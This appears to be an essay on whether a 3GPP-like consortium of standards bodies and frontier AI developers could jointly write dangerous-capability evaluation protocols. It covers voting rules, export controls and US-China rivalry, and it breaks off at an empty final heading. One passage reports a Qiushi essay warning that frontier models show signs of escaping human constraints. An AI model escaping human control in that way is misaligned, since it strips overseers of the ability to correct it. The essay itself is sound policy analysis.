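# Could a 3GPP-style consortium coordinate frontier AI safety specifications?

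## What 3GPP does and what would be copied

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) is a joint project of seven standards bodies from Asia, Europe and North America that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Competing makers of phones, chips and network equipment send engineers to its meetings, where they agree on the specifications that all their products will follow. 5G networks worldwide use these specifications. A similar body for artificial intelligence would bring together the companies that train the most capable AI models to write common specifications for testing those models for dangerous abilities. Whether this could work depends on what 3GPP does and how closely AI safety resembles the problem 3GPP solved.

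### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a published document that defines how to make, connect or measure something, so that people who have never met can produce parts that fit together or results they can compare. Screw threads and A4 paper both follow standards. Engineers work from specifications, which state requirements or test methods precisely enough for someone else to check whether a product conforms. For example, a specification could include "The phone shall respond within 10 milliseconds of the end of the request", but "The phone shall respond quickly" would be too vague.

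A standards body brings interested parties together, runs the process they use to agree on a text, and publishes it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a large standards body, reported 938 members from 64 countries and 3,913 published documents for 2024. Following a standard is normally voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it.

Mobile telephony depends on shared standards. A call passes through a handset, a radio mast and a core network (the equipment that routes traffic and keeps track of subscribers), which may come from three different manufacturers. The phone cannot register with the network unless all three manufacturers have agreed on the same frequencies, timing and message formats. In the early 1980s European countries ran several incompatible analogue systems, so a phone from one country was often useless in the next. GSM, the digital system that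 European engineers then standardised, removed that obstacle. By the third generation (3G), engineers at Fujitsu described worldwide roaming and mobile multimedia as the most fundamental requirement of the standardisation effort. Vendors still compete under a common standard, and the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson describes in *network standards* how they build rival products on it.

### The founding of 3GPP and its rival

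In the late 1990s ETSI wanted the successor to GSM to work worldwide, but as a European body it could set standards only for Europe. Japan, South Korea and the United States had their own standards bodies. The regional bodies therefore formed a partnership project to draft one set of specifications together, which each would then publish at home as its own standard.

ETSI's members initially kept some of the GSM work. According to 3GPP's *20 Years* (2018), an extraordinary assembly in September 1998 voted 92.62% in favour of creating the project, but a proposal to include the evolution of the GSM core network failed with 63.4% in favour. A compromise that passed with 94.5% let the new project develop the core network and left specifically European features of GSM with an ETSI committee.

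Five bodies signed the founding agreement in Copenhagen on 4 December 1998: ETSI from Europe, ARIB and TTC from Japan, TTA from South Korea, and Committee T1 from the United States. 3GPP's *Third Generation Partnership Project Agreement* (1998) is six pages long, including signatures. It commits the partners to produce globally applicable specifications for a 3G system and to convert them into their own standards, but does not create a legal entity. The technical groups first met three days after the signing.

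The project was international, but it covered only one family of technology. Many American and Korean operators ran networks of a different design, whose 3G successor was cdma2000. Tech Insider's *3rd Generation Partnership Project 2*, a 1999 text by the US Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), gives TIA's account of the dispute. ETSI approached the American bodies in March 1998, but board members of the American National Standards Institute found the offer too narrow and wanted one umbrella project for both families. After a meeting in London in July, ETSI announced that it would not include technologies outside GSM, and the Americans proposed a second project, 3GPP2. TIA set the standards for the excluded technology, so this is one party's account, but the trade press of the time also expected a split. RCR Wireless' *FIVE AGREE ON 3G; TWO STILL DON'T* quotes the head of the American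 delegation at the Copenhagen signing on "friendly competition".

Ericsson and the American chip company Qualcomm each said that the other's system needed its patents, and each threatened to withhold licences. They also disagreed about the chip rate, the speed at which the radio transmits its spreading code. Ericsson offered to come down from 4.096 to 3.84 million chips per second, but RCR Wireless reported that Qualcomm rejected the offer immediately. Qualcomm held out for 3.6864 million, about 4% lower than Ericsson's offer, which suited an upgrade from existing American networks.

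Both projects went ahead. By 2003, the rival project had five partner bodies and more than 70 member companies, according to *3GPP2* (Okinaka, 2003), a seminar talk by the chair of the project's steering committee. Four of those five bodies, from China, Japan and South Korea, are partners in 3GPP today, so the projects were divided more by technology than by country. The rivalry faded with the fourth generation, when cdma2000 operators such as Verizon moved to LTE, the 3GPP system.

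### 3GPP today

3GPP's working procedures, which took effect in February 2025, list seven Organizational Partners, the recognised standards bodies that jointly run the project (3GPP, 2025). China's CCSA and India's TSDSI have joined since the founding, and ATIS has replaced Committee T1, which it sponsored, as the American partner. A company must belong to one of the seven to take part as an Individual Member.

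Delegates from the companies write the text in sixteen working groups, which report to three Technical Specification Groups: one for the radio network, one for the core network and terminals, and one for services and overall architecture. In December 2025 the chairs of those three groups came from Samsung, Huawei and Intel respectively. The groups decide by consensus wherever they can. According to *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a topic usually begins as a study, which produces a feasibility report, and then becomes a work item, which produces a specification. Requirements come first, then architecture, then detailed protocols. 3GPP bundles the results into numbered releases. The working-group study of the 6G radio began in June 2025, and the specification work is scheduled to finish in December 2028.

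3GPP (2025) counted 856 member companies and organisations in its December newsletter, along with 176 meetings and 27,000 delegate registrations for the year. Registrations overstate the number of people because the same engineers attend repeatedly. Ericsson's *3GPP Fact Sheet* (2022) reports 17,394 registrations but 3,750 different delegates in 2021. It also reports that members submitted 95,597 technical documents that year, of which the groups approved 26,972, or 28%. There were 1,665 technical specifications in June 2022. Newer counts cover only parts of the project. *The group and its six rooms*, an outside tally, lists 1,059 active specifications and reports in the radio group alone in August 2026. *Cheat sheet*, from the same site, lists 689 requests to change 114 specifications at a single meeting of the services group in June 2026. Much of 3GPP's work is this kind of maintenance.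 According to 3GPP's *Specifications by Series*, the documents become official only when the partner bodies publish them.

3GPP already deals with AI, though only as a component of networks. Ngo and colleagues report that its members specify supporting functions, such as data collection and performance monitoring, but leave the AI models themselves unstandardised. An AI safety consortium would find little to reuse in these specifications, so it would be copying 3GPP's organisation and procedures.

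### Frontier developers and evaluation protocols

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. These companies test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for such a test, covering the tasks, the tools and effort allowed, the scoring and the reporting.

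A protocol for testing whether a model can break into company networks without human help might have testers build 50 simulated networks, each with a secret file on a protected server. The model gets a command line and a fixed set of security tools, but no internet access. It may attack each network ten times, for up to four hours each time. A network counts as breached if at least one attempt retrieves the file. Testers then report the share of networks breached, the number of attempts and the exact model version.

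Small choices in such a text change the result a great deal. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Without a shared protocol, two laboratories with equally capable models could truthfully publish 10% and 65%, and a reader would conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other.

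It would not settle what anybody should do about a score of 65%. An AI safety specification could fix any of three things:

- **Measurement:** how to run and score the test, as in the protocol above.
- **Threshold:** the result at which a stated safety measure becomes due, for instance 20 breached networks out of 50.
- **Required response:** what the developer must then do, for instance hold back the release until its safeguards have withstood an outside attack.

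People can agree on the measurement and still disagree about the threshold and the required response, because a threshold depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable and a response requires the developer to spend money or time. One body doesn't have to decide all three. For mobile phones, engineers in international standards committees wrote the methods for measuring how much radio energy a user's head absorbs. The limits, which 3GPP did not set, are 1.6 watts per kilogram in the United States and 2 in Europe, averaged over different amounts of tissue. Regulators can keep a phone that exceeds the limit off the market.

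### Galmar's proposal

In *Achieving Global AI Governance* (2024), Bruno Galmar suggests that AI governance might follow 3GPP's example if the aim is to deploy AI across the world as smoothly as mobile phones. Galmar teaches at National Central University in Taiwan, and he read 3GPP specifications as a junior engineer working on 3G phones from 2003 to 2005. The paper responds to France's campaign for a worldwide AI organisation. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, had said that global governance is historically hard to establish and had cited open-source software as a case where it worked. Galmar offers 3GPP as another. He suggests that 3GPP's Organizational Partners could lead on specific technical standards, though he notes that a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC has already produced some for AI.

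Galmar then qualifies the idea heavily. When 2G and 3G phones spread, safety guidelines addressed people's worries about electromagnetic waves, but he recalls no document that assessed risks to society. He now sees students use smartphones in ways he considers addictive, which he never anticipated as an engineer, and he suspects that the seamless service he was working on contributed. He does not hold the industry solely responsible, but he warns that copying 3GPP's model "with minimal inputs from civil society" could bring further social problems. He is glad that AI governance seems to be starting from risks and ethics instead.

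The omission Galmar describes could stem from a fault in 3GPP's remit or in its choice of participants. The founding agreement concerns working networks and roaming, and preventing harm to users is not among its purposes. A consortium for AI safety would correct that, because safety would be its purpose. But adding safety to the remit would not by itself bring in anyone from outside the industry. Besides the companies, 3GPP admits Market Representation Partners, which are mostly industry associations and are there to convey what the market wants. Galmar's own failure to foresee phone addiction suggests that competent engineers can miss a harm that nobody has asked them to look for.

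Galmar's short opinion piece draws an analogy about deployment, where 3GPP's record is strong, but a safety specification would sometimes hold deployment back. He does not discuss evaluation protocols or what firms would do when a specification costs them sales, so the case for an AI safety consortium needs premises he does not supply.

### The premises of the argument

The argument from 3GPP's success to the prospects of a similar body for AI has six premises. How strong each premise must be depends on what the specifications cover. The fourth can be much weaker if the body standardizes only measurement than if it also sets thresholds and required responses.

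1. **Rival states' bodies can share one project.** American, Chinese and European standards bodies are partners in 3GPP. Recognised bodies from the same places would jointly run a project on AI safety.
2. **Rivals can draft one text.** Engineers from competing frontier developers would propose wording, criticise one another's proposals and settle on a single specification.
3. **Contributors are rewarded.** Drafting takes skilled people away from other work. Hellman and Peisa, in *What It Takes to Lead in 6G Standardization*, put Ericsson's total at more than 90,000 technical contributions to 3GPP, and owners of patents that the standard requires can earn royalties on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Some return, in money or otherwise, would draw frontier developers into the same effort.
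4. **Firms will comply.** Developers would follow the finished specification, even when a test result obliged them to spend more or release later.
5. **Evaluations can be specified.** Experts could write protocols so exact that two competent teams testing the same model would reach the same result, and could keep those protocols valid as models improve.
6. **Secrecy and antitrust law leave room.** Developers and governments could disclose enough about models and tests to write the protocols without giving away what they need to protect, and competition law would permit rival laboratories to agree on them.

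## Organizational partners and rival states

Standards bodies recognised by governments, not governments themselves, signed the agreement that created 3GPP. These bodies act as intermediaries between the companies that write the specifications and the states where those companies sell. An AI safety consortium with American and Chinese members would need similar intermediaries, and they would have to keep working together during disputes between their governments.

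### Joint ownership and conversion

The newest version of 3GPP's working procedures took effect on 13 January 2026. 3GPP is not a legal entity, so it cannot own a document or sign a contract in its own name. Its seven Organizational Partners, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India, do both on its behalf. They jointly own the copyright in the specifications, set the project's scope, manage its resources and provide its support staff. They must confirm every year that the project should continue.

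Article 47 commits the partners to use their best endeavours to convert finished specifications into their own standards in good time, and urges them not to change the technical content. They may add non-technical material that their publications need and note which options they have chosen. If a partner's public consultation raises an objection that cannot be resolved, the partner should refer it to the responsible technical group. China and Europe therefore each publish their own standard with the same technical content, and neither has to cite a foreign document in its laws.

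The lack of a legal entity would matter more for an AI consortium than it does for 3GPP. 3GPP publishes its specifications, so owning them jointly requires little trust. An evaluation consortium would also have held-out test items, which testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. A legal entity would have to store these items, and if that entity were one of the partners, its rivals would depend on its honesty.

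### Admission

Article 6 opens the partnership to any standards organisation, wherever it is, that meets four conditions:

- It has official recognition, with the authority to define, publish and set standards in its nation or region.
- Its patent policy is compatible with those of the existing partners.
- It commits itself to all or part of 3GPP's scope.
- It signs the partnership agreement.

Under Article 7, Market Representation Partners have no authority to set standards and can join only if the Organizational Partners invite them. They help decide whether to admit new partners or dissolve the project, but have no vote in the committee that runs it. Applicants must also fully support 3GPP's goals and avoid activities that conflict with them. A consumer group that wanted people to use their phones less could hardly qualify. The same wording in an AI consortium would shut out critics who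 want slower releases, so Galmar's worry about civil society having no voice would fully apply.

Companies join 3GPP through its Organizational Partners, and a large company can hold several memberships through different partners. ETSI has many members with headquarters outside Europe. An American AI developer could likewise join an AI consortium through a European body if the US government withdrew, provided American law still let it attend.

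### Five votes out of seven

The Project Co-ordination Group, which oversees 3GPP, meets at least twice a year. It adopts new work items, hears appeals and appoints the chairs whom the Technical Specification Groups elect. Its members try to reach consensus first. If they fail, the chair can call a vote. Each Organizational Partner has one vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast.

When all seven partners vote, five votes make 71.4% and four make 57.1%, so any five partners can pass a proposal and any three can block it. Abstentions do not count as votes cast. If two partners abstain, three of the five votes make only 60%, so the proposal needs four and two opponents can block it. Neither the American nor the Chinese partner has a veto on its own, and when all seven vote, the two cannot block a proposal even together.

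Neither the United States nor China would accept such terms in the UN Security Council. Both probably tolerate them here because the committee mostly handles procedure, while the companies settle the technical content in groups with their own voting rules. The stakes would be much higher if the same five votes could approve a threshold that delayed an American or a Chinese model.

3GPP has other protections against domination by one country's firms. The committee can refuse to appoint an elected chair if there is a severe company or geographical imbalance. Since February 2025, no more than two of a working group's three elected leaders may come from companies with the same home partner. After four years with two such leaders, the group may have only one for the next four, unless nobody else stands.

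### Regional options

Some national differences come from law, so engineers cannot remove them through negotiation. Article 3 requires 3GPP's specifications to include options that reflect regional or national regulatory requirements, and the technical groups are not to debate whether to include them. The specifications for public warning messages, for example, have separate requirements for Japan's earthquake and tsunami alerts and for American emergency alerts.

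An AI consortium could use this rule to separate measurement from thresholds. Its members would agree on how to count breached networks in a break-in test, and each region would then set its own threshold: 20 networks out of 50 in one, 30 in another, and no threshold in a third. A developer would run the test once and check the result against each region's threshold. The drawback is that any state could choose not to set a threshold.

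The rule would also admit requirements that other members dislike. Chinese standards for generative AI cover content security as well as dangerous capabilities. If a Chinese regulation required a test for politically forbidden answers, Article 3 would require the working group to include it as a Chinese option without discussing its merits. Western laboratories might accept an annex that bound nobody outside China, but their names would still be on the document.

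### Who the AI partners could be

Accredited standards bodies already meet the conditions of Article 6. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, brings together national standards bodies. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, counted 39 participating and 26 observing members, 31 published standards and 35 in preparation. Fort considers the committee broad and trusted but slow and short of AI expertise. It typically revises a standard every five years. The national bodies are generalists that collect opinions from domestic stakeholders, and Fort warns that this could lead to industry capture.

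A 3GPP-style structure would address part of this complaint, because its partners do not have to supply the expertise. If frontier developers sent their own researchers to the working groups, the accredited bodies could handle only recognition and publishing. But the danger of capture would grow, because the developers would be supplying nearly all the expertise.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications, announced a focus group on 9 July 2026 to keep AI agents identifiable, accountable and under human control, according to The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). Agents are systems that act on a user's behalf, but they can also impersonate people or make decisions that nobody authorised. The first two meetings are scheduled for Paris in November and Geneva in January. The group will probably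 produce technical recommendations, which the ITU cannot enforce. The group's stated aims concern identity and limits on authority, so tests for dangerous abilities would be an extra task.

The ITU has both the American and Chinese governments as members, but it may struggle to attract the companies. Fort reports complaints that its procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including major US companies, have dropped out.

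AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical organisations with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Britain's had about £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for a year and around a dozen staff. The institutes know far more about testing models than a national standards body does, and they already run joint tests through an international network.

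AI safety institutes fit Article 6 badly. Most have no authority to set standards, and Fort accepts that governments would have to widen the institutes' mandates and enlarge their staffs. The institutes also have no member companies, so firms could not join through them as they do through 3GPP's partners. Governments also reorganize them often. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that the British institute was reorganized again in July, when it moved to a taskforce that answers directly to the Prime Minister.

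A Chinese counterpart is harder to identify. Fort names two candidates: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. CAICT is the better match for Article 6 because it already works on Chinese AI standards. Araujo and colleagues also found a Chinese AI Safety Network, but it had few visible links to the government.

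The developers could also form their own body without state-recognised partners. They have the models and many of the best testers, and they could start at once. Under 3GPP's rules, such a body could join only as an adviser on the market. More importantly, a text written by companies alone would not automatically become a national standard, so each government would have to decide for itself whether to trust it. Chinese and American firms would also be meeting without government backing, even though US export law can make it an offence to discuss technical matters with a Chinese company.

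Accredited bodies therefore seem the most workable partners. Developers would be members, and the safety institutes would provide test methods and independent criticism. The institutes could take part through their national standards bodies, which is roughly what Fort suggests for SC 42.

### Fort's membership models

Choosing the countries is separate from choosing the bodies. Fort rates three groups on responsiveness (how quickly each could write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether a broad range of countries and interests would accept its standards) and expertise.

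| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries allied or friendly with one another, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing and measurement |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
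| The worldwide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary, interfaces between systems |

The ratings are one author's judgements, and they count against a 3GPP for AI. Fort assigns thresholds and test methods to the like-minded group because both depend on its members' values and how much risk they accept. If China took part, Fort would start with management standards that build trust. But regional options would let the partners share test methods without agreeing on thresholds.

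Fort also suggests the like-minded group could write a standard and submit it to SC 42 later. China would then receive a finished text it had no part in drafting, and Fort thinks China might reject the process as illegitimate. In 3GPP, Chinese companies help write each release from the start.

### Huawei on the Entity List

The best test of whether such a partnership survives a conflict between states came in 2019. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, was one of the largest contributors to 5G. In February, ETSI's Adrian Scrase said that the company was a member of 3GPP and had every right to contribute (Fierce Wireless, *Huawei maintains seat at standards table despite geopolitical woes*, 2019).

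On 16 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List, so American exporters needed a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology. The department cited a significant risk that Huawei would act against US national security or foreign policy interests. Engineers explain technology to one another at standards meetings, so an American who answered a question from Huawei might now be exporting without a licence. Within a week the Bureau issued a temporary licence that allowed, among other things, the contact necessary for developing 5G standards in a recognised body.

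3GPP's formal meetings continued, but the informal conversations around them suffered. Delegates normally do much of the work on contentious points in hallways and at the back of the room. *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* (Dano, 2019) cites the analyst Mike Thelander, who wrote about the June meeting in California. He reported that these conversations had stopped between Huawei and US-based companies, apparently under rules that the companies had set for themselves. Reuters reported similar restrictions at Intel, Qualcomm and InterDigital, citing unnamed sources. One Western operator told Thelander that Huawei did not want to deal with any of the operator's American employees. A 3GPP spokesman described the approach as "business-as-usual", while analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the risk of a breakdown was "pretty high".

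Standards organisations asked Washington for an exemption. RCR Wireless (2019) quoted a letter warning that excluding large companies from US-based efforts could lead to competing standards and "standards wars". At first, the Bureau instead removed the clause on 5G standards when it extended the temporary licence in August. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2019) reported that the Bureau considered existing regulations sufficient.

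Companies then had to work out for themselves what the existing regulations allowed, and standards bodies reached different conclusions. Livingood, who chaired the board of the company behind the Internet Engineering Task Force, announced that it saw no need to change its practices. IEEE, the engineers' association, told organisers of its conferences to keep listed parties out of non-public technical discussions. The listing was supposed to help the American side, but PhoneArena's *U.S. tech firms will be allowed to work with Huawei* reports that American engineers sat silent in 5G meetings, which gave Huawei a stronger voice.

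### The exemptions for standards work

The Bureau of Industry and Security reversed course in three steps. Its *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let American firms share technology from the least restricted export categories with Huawei without a licence, if they did so to develop a standard in a recognised kind of standards organisation. ANSI noted that the change covered Huawei and its affiliates but no other listed company, which turned out to be a serious gap. According to the Bureau (2024), American firms stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because other listed companies were present. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

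A September 2022 rule extended the exemption to other companies on the list, but not to those listed under certain newer provisions, and more than 400 had been added that way by 2024. One organisation told the Bureau that without a broader rule, its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed party might appear. In July 2024 the Bureau removed qualifying standards work from the export regulations altogether. It concluded that the threat to national security from losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology.

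Two details of the 2024 rule suit AI safety. The Bureau dropped the condition that compliance with the standard must be voluntary, so work on a specification could qualify even if a regulator later made it binding. The rule also covers activities that follow publication, such as checking whether a product conforms. But the technology must be low-level, with an exception for some cryptography, and the standard must be published or intended for publication. A written procedure for running and scoring a test could probably meet both conditions. Detailed test items on pathogens or attack software might fail, because export controls on such material are stricter.

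An AI consortium would also include organisations on the Entity List. In 2025 the Bureau listed the Chinese developer Zhipu and BAAI, one of the two bodies that Fort had proposed as China's counterpart to a safety institute.

3GPP survived the US restrictions and went on to new releases of 5G, with Huawei and Intel employees among the chairs of its technical groups. It is unclear how much the restrictions delayed or weakened its specifications, since the accounts come mainly from people at the meetings and from firms that wanted an exemption. The government's reason for granting one is clearer. American companies would have to build products to the 5G standard whoever wrote it, so by staying silent they lost influence over their own market. A safety specification would give the government the same reason to keep American companies involved only if customers or regulators somewhere will require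 American models to meet it.

### Distillation, Qiushi and the Manchester Compact

American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying the AI models that a consortium would test. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. One US official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers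 considered it one factor among several.

The accusation matters for evaluations because anyone who tests a model also collects its outputs. A break-in test with 50 networks and ten attempts on each yields 500 records of how a frontier model attacks a network, some of them hours long. An American developer would not want a Chinese tester to keep those records. Developers could largely avoid this problem by running the tests themselves and publishing only the scores, but the other side would then have to trust the scores.

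There are also signs of common ground. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials regard loss of control as a purely Western worry.

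Britain wants to turn such concern into an agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham announced the plan only on 30 November 2026, and recent G20 texts have a different emphasis. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

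A compact of this kind would state principles without defining what an independent check consists of. Governments that had promised such checks would need a protocol, so they could become a consortium's first users. A protocol written by their own recognised standards bodies would be easier for them to adopt than one from a foreign laboratory.

### What rivals could write together

The risks of cooperation also depend on what the rivals work on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They conclude that protocols and verification mechanisms (ways to confirm claims about an AI system or its hardware) are easier for rivals to work on together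 than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

This favours a consortium that writes protocols less than it first seems to, because Bucknall and colleagues use "protocols" to mean codified procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks and incident-reporting rules. These mostly record what all sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Bucknall and colleagues class tests of models as evaluations, which they judge harder to cooperate on. An evaluation protocol belongs to both categories, and its parts carry different risks.

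For the break-in test, the rules on how many attempts a model gets, how to count a breach and which model version to report would be fairly safe to share. The instructions that bring out a model's best performance would be risky to share, because a rival could use them to make its own model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt and greatly improved results on many tasks. The scoring could also help a developer build a better hacking model by measuring its progress. If the simulated networks resembled real American or Chinese infrastructure, their designs would point to weaknesses in it.

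Bucknall and colleagues see more room for cooperation on tests for false or biased content, research on making evaluations reliable, and general testing software such as Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot*. This work is useful but avoids the abilities that worry governments most. For sensitive subjects, they cite two precedents from arms control. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed others to fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew beforehand how much a flight could reveal. A protocol could similarly limit disclosure by fixing in advance which scores a developer reports and which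 records it keeps.

Writing the text together carries its own risk, because states and companies use standards bodies to further their interests. Bucknall and colleagues describe how China has made foreign firms follow ITU standards promoted largely by Chinese companies. They consider such misuse the exception and find that the most influential bodies still function well. Their assessments are qualitative, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The distillation dispute has since made their concern about helping a rival more urgent.

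A joint US-Chinese protocol for testing dangerous abilities would therefore probably leave the attack tools and the best prompting techniques to each country's own testers. A team that is better at drawing out a model's abilities will get a higher score from the same model, so scores would still depend partly on who ran the test, which a shared protocol is meant to prevent.

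## Contributions, working groups and consensus

Recognised partners and export exemptions only allow rival companies to meet. The companies must then choose between proposals that favour different firms and produce a single text. 3GPP's members do this by splitting the work into thousands of small decisions and seeking broad agreement on each.

### From idea to frozen release

Under 3GPP's working procedures, a new work item needs the support of at least four Individual Members, who are named in the proposal and should help draft the text. The proposal also names a rapporteur, who answers technical questions and reports on progress. Once the Technical Specification Group approves the item, the Project Co-ordination Group adopts it unless a member or partner raises a substantial objection by the end of the following month. If an item makes no progress for about six months, the Technical Specification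 Group considers stopping it.

An AI consortium with six laboratories would need a threshold below four supporters. Four would be two-thirds of the membership, so any three laboratories could keep a test off the agenda by declining to sign.

Ngo and colleagues describe the study that preceded the 6G specification. The services working group collected use cases and possible requirements in a report, which its parent group approved in March 2026. By the end of June, the working group had written about a fifth of the specification itself, and the draft contained 163 potential requirements. One target gives the network 50 milliseconds to deliver a 400-kilobyte burst of data for AI image generation. The group plans to freeze the requirements in March 2027, after which members can correct errors but not add features. The architecture should follow in June 2028, the protocols in December 2028 and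 the detailed interface definitions in March 2029.

Members supply the wording through contributions. Each contribution gets a number and, after discussion, one status from a fixed list. According to *How a 3GPP meeting decides, and the word it decides in*, a guide built from 3GPP's records, "agreed" means that a higher group still has to confirm the decision, while "approved" means that the decision is final. Most changes are therefore agreed by working groups and then approved by the Technical Specification Groups at quarterly plenaries. A group can also merge a document into another, postpone it or mark it "not pursued", a phrase that replaced "rejected" because some people found it too harsh. Groups can decide by email between meetings. In the guide's example, members have two weeks to comment, and silence counts as agreement.

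When a draft becomes stable, the Technical Specification Group takes control of it, and anyone who wants to alter it must submit a change request. *How standards actually get made* (2026), quoting 3GPP, defines this as a formal proposal on a standard form. By August 2026, the records held 1.63 million meeting documents, of which 516,786 were change requests.

This procedure would suit an evaluation protocol well. A laboratory that thought ten attempts too few for the break-in test would have to propose replacement wording, such as "twenty attempts of up to four hours each", rather than just complain that the test was unrealistic. Its rivals would then have to respond to that wording. The public record would show which laboratory had asked for each change.

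### Consensus and working agreements

3GPP defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interest". The group must also have tried to consider every view and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is not required, so a delegate who dislikes a minor clause cannot hold up the text, but a large network operator that keeps objecting to a central feature probably can. The chair has to judge how much an objection counts.

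If a clear majority favours one approach and a small minority will not give way, the chair can declare a working agreement. Annex G of the procedures sets out what happens next:

1. The meeting report records the agreement, and work continues on that basis at once.
2. The project publishes the agreement on its website with a deadline for challenges, seven days before the meeting that would hold a vote.
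3. If nobody challenges it by then, it stands.
4. If a member does, the group votes. The agreement survives with at least 71% of the votes cast. Otherwise the group reverses every change that relied on it and goes back to looking for consensus.

3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* lists 59 agreements from August 2011 to August 2024 and their outcomes, not counting one duplicate. Nobody challenged 37 of them in time. Members reached a compromise on seven, and opponents withdrew in another seven cases. The other eight went to a deciding vote, and the majority's position failed in five of them. In one of these, in March 2019, the radio group had approved three change requests over the objections of just two companies. The later vote went against the changes, so either other members had doubts they hadn't voiced or the two companies won them over.

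Two entries resemble safety thresholds because they limit how much phones may interfere with other people's radios. By February 2012, members had long argued over how much stray power a phone could emit into frequencies used by narrow-band radio systems. A substantial majority wanted a limit of −53 dBm in 6.25 kHz, or about five billionths of a watt, and a plenary vote confirmed it. In 2014 a working group restricted phones' transmitting power to protect public-safety radio. Qualcomm kept objecting, but nobody challenged the decision before the deadline. A committee of competing companies can therefore impose a costly limit on a member, at least when that member is one of dozens.

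A negotiated number can be arbitrary. Another entry records that in June 2014 a group settled a disputed figure by averaging all the companies' proposals, then averaging the result with the second least stringent proposal. Suppose six AI laboratories used this formula to decide how many of 50 networks a model would have to breach for its release to be delayed, and proposed 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40. The average is 23.3 and the second least stringent proposal is 30, so the threshold would be 26.7. The laboratory that proposed 30 could have raised it to 32.5 by proposing 40. The formula always produces a number, but it rewards exaggeration and ignores how much damage a model could cause.

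### How a vote works

A chair who cannot find consensus may call a vote. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, as in the Project Co-ordination Group. Normally, at least 30% of the members on the group's voting list must vote, though 3GPP waives this quorum for challenges to working agreements. The chair has to ask a yes-or-no question. To choose between options A and B, the group votes on one, then on the other if the first fails. The chair picks which goes first. If 60% of members want A, 40% want B and nobody gives way, neither passes.

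A member normally gains a vote at the second face-to-face meeting it attends and loses it after missing three in a row. Delegates who follow a face-to-face meeting remotely can neither vote nor object. These rules stop a company from sending people just for a single ballot, but regular attendance is expensive, and a safety charity with two researchers would struggle to keep its vote in one AI working group, let alone several. Once it had earned a vote, the charity could give its proxy to an ally, since each voting member may carry up to five.

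Technical votes are rare relative to the tens of thousands of documents members submit every year. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 technical ballots between March 2021 and May 2025, compared with more than a hundred elections for chairs and vice chairs. The possibility of a vote probably matters more than the votes themselves, because it gives a minority that expects to lose a reason to settle and a majority short of 71% a reason to make concessions.

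### Six laboratories and the 71% rule

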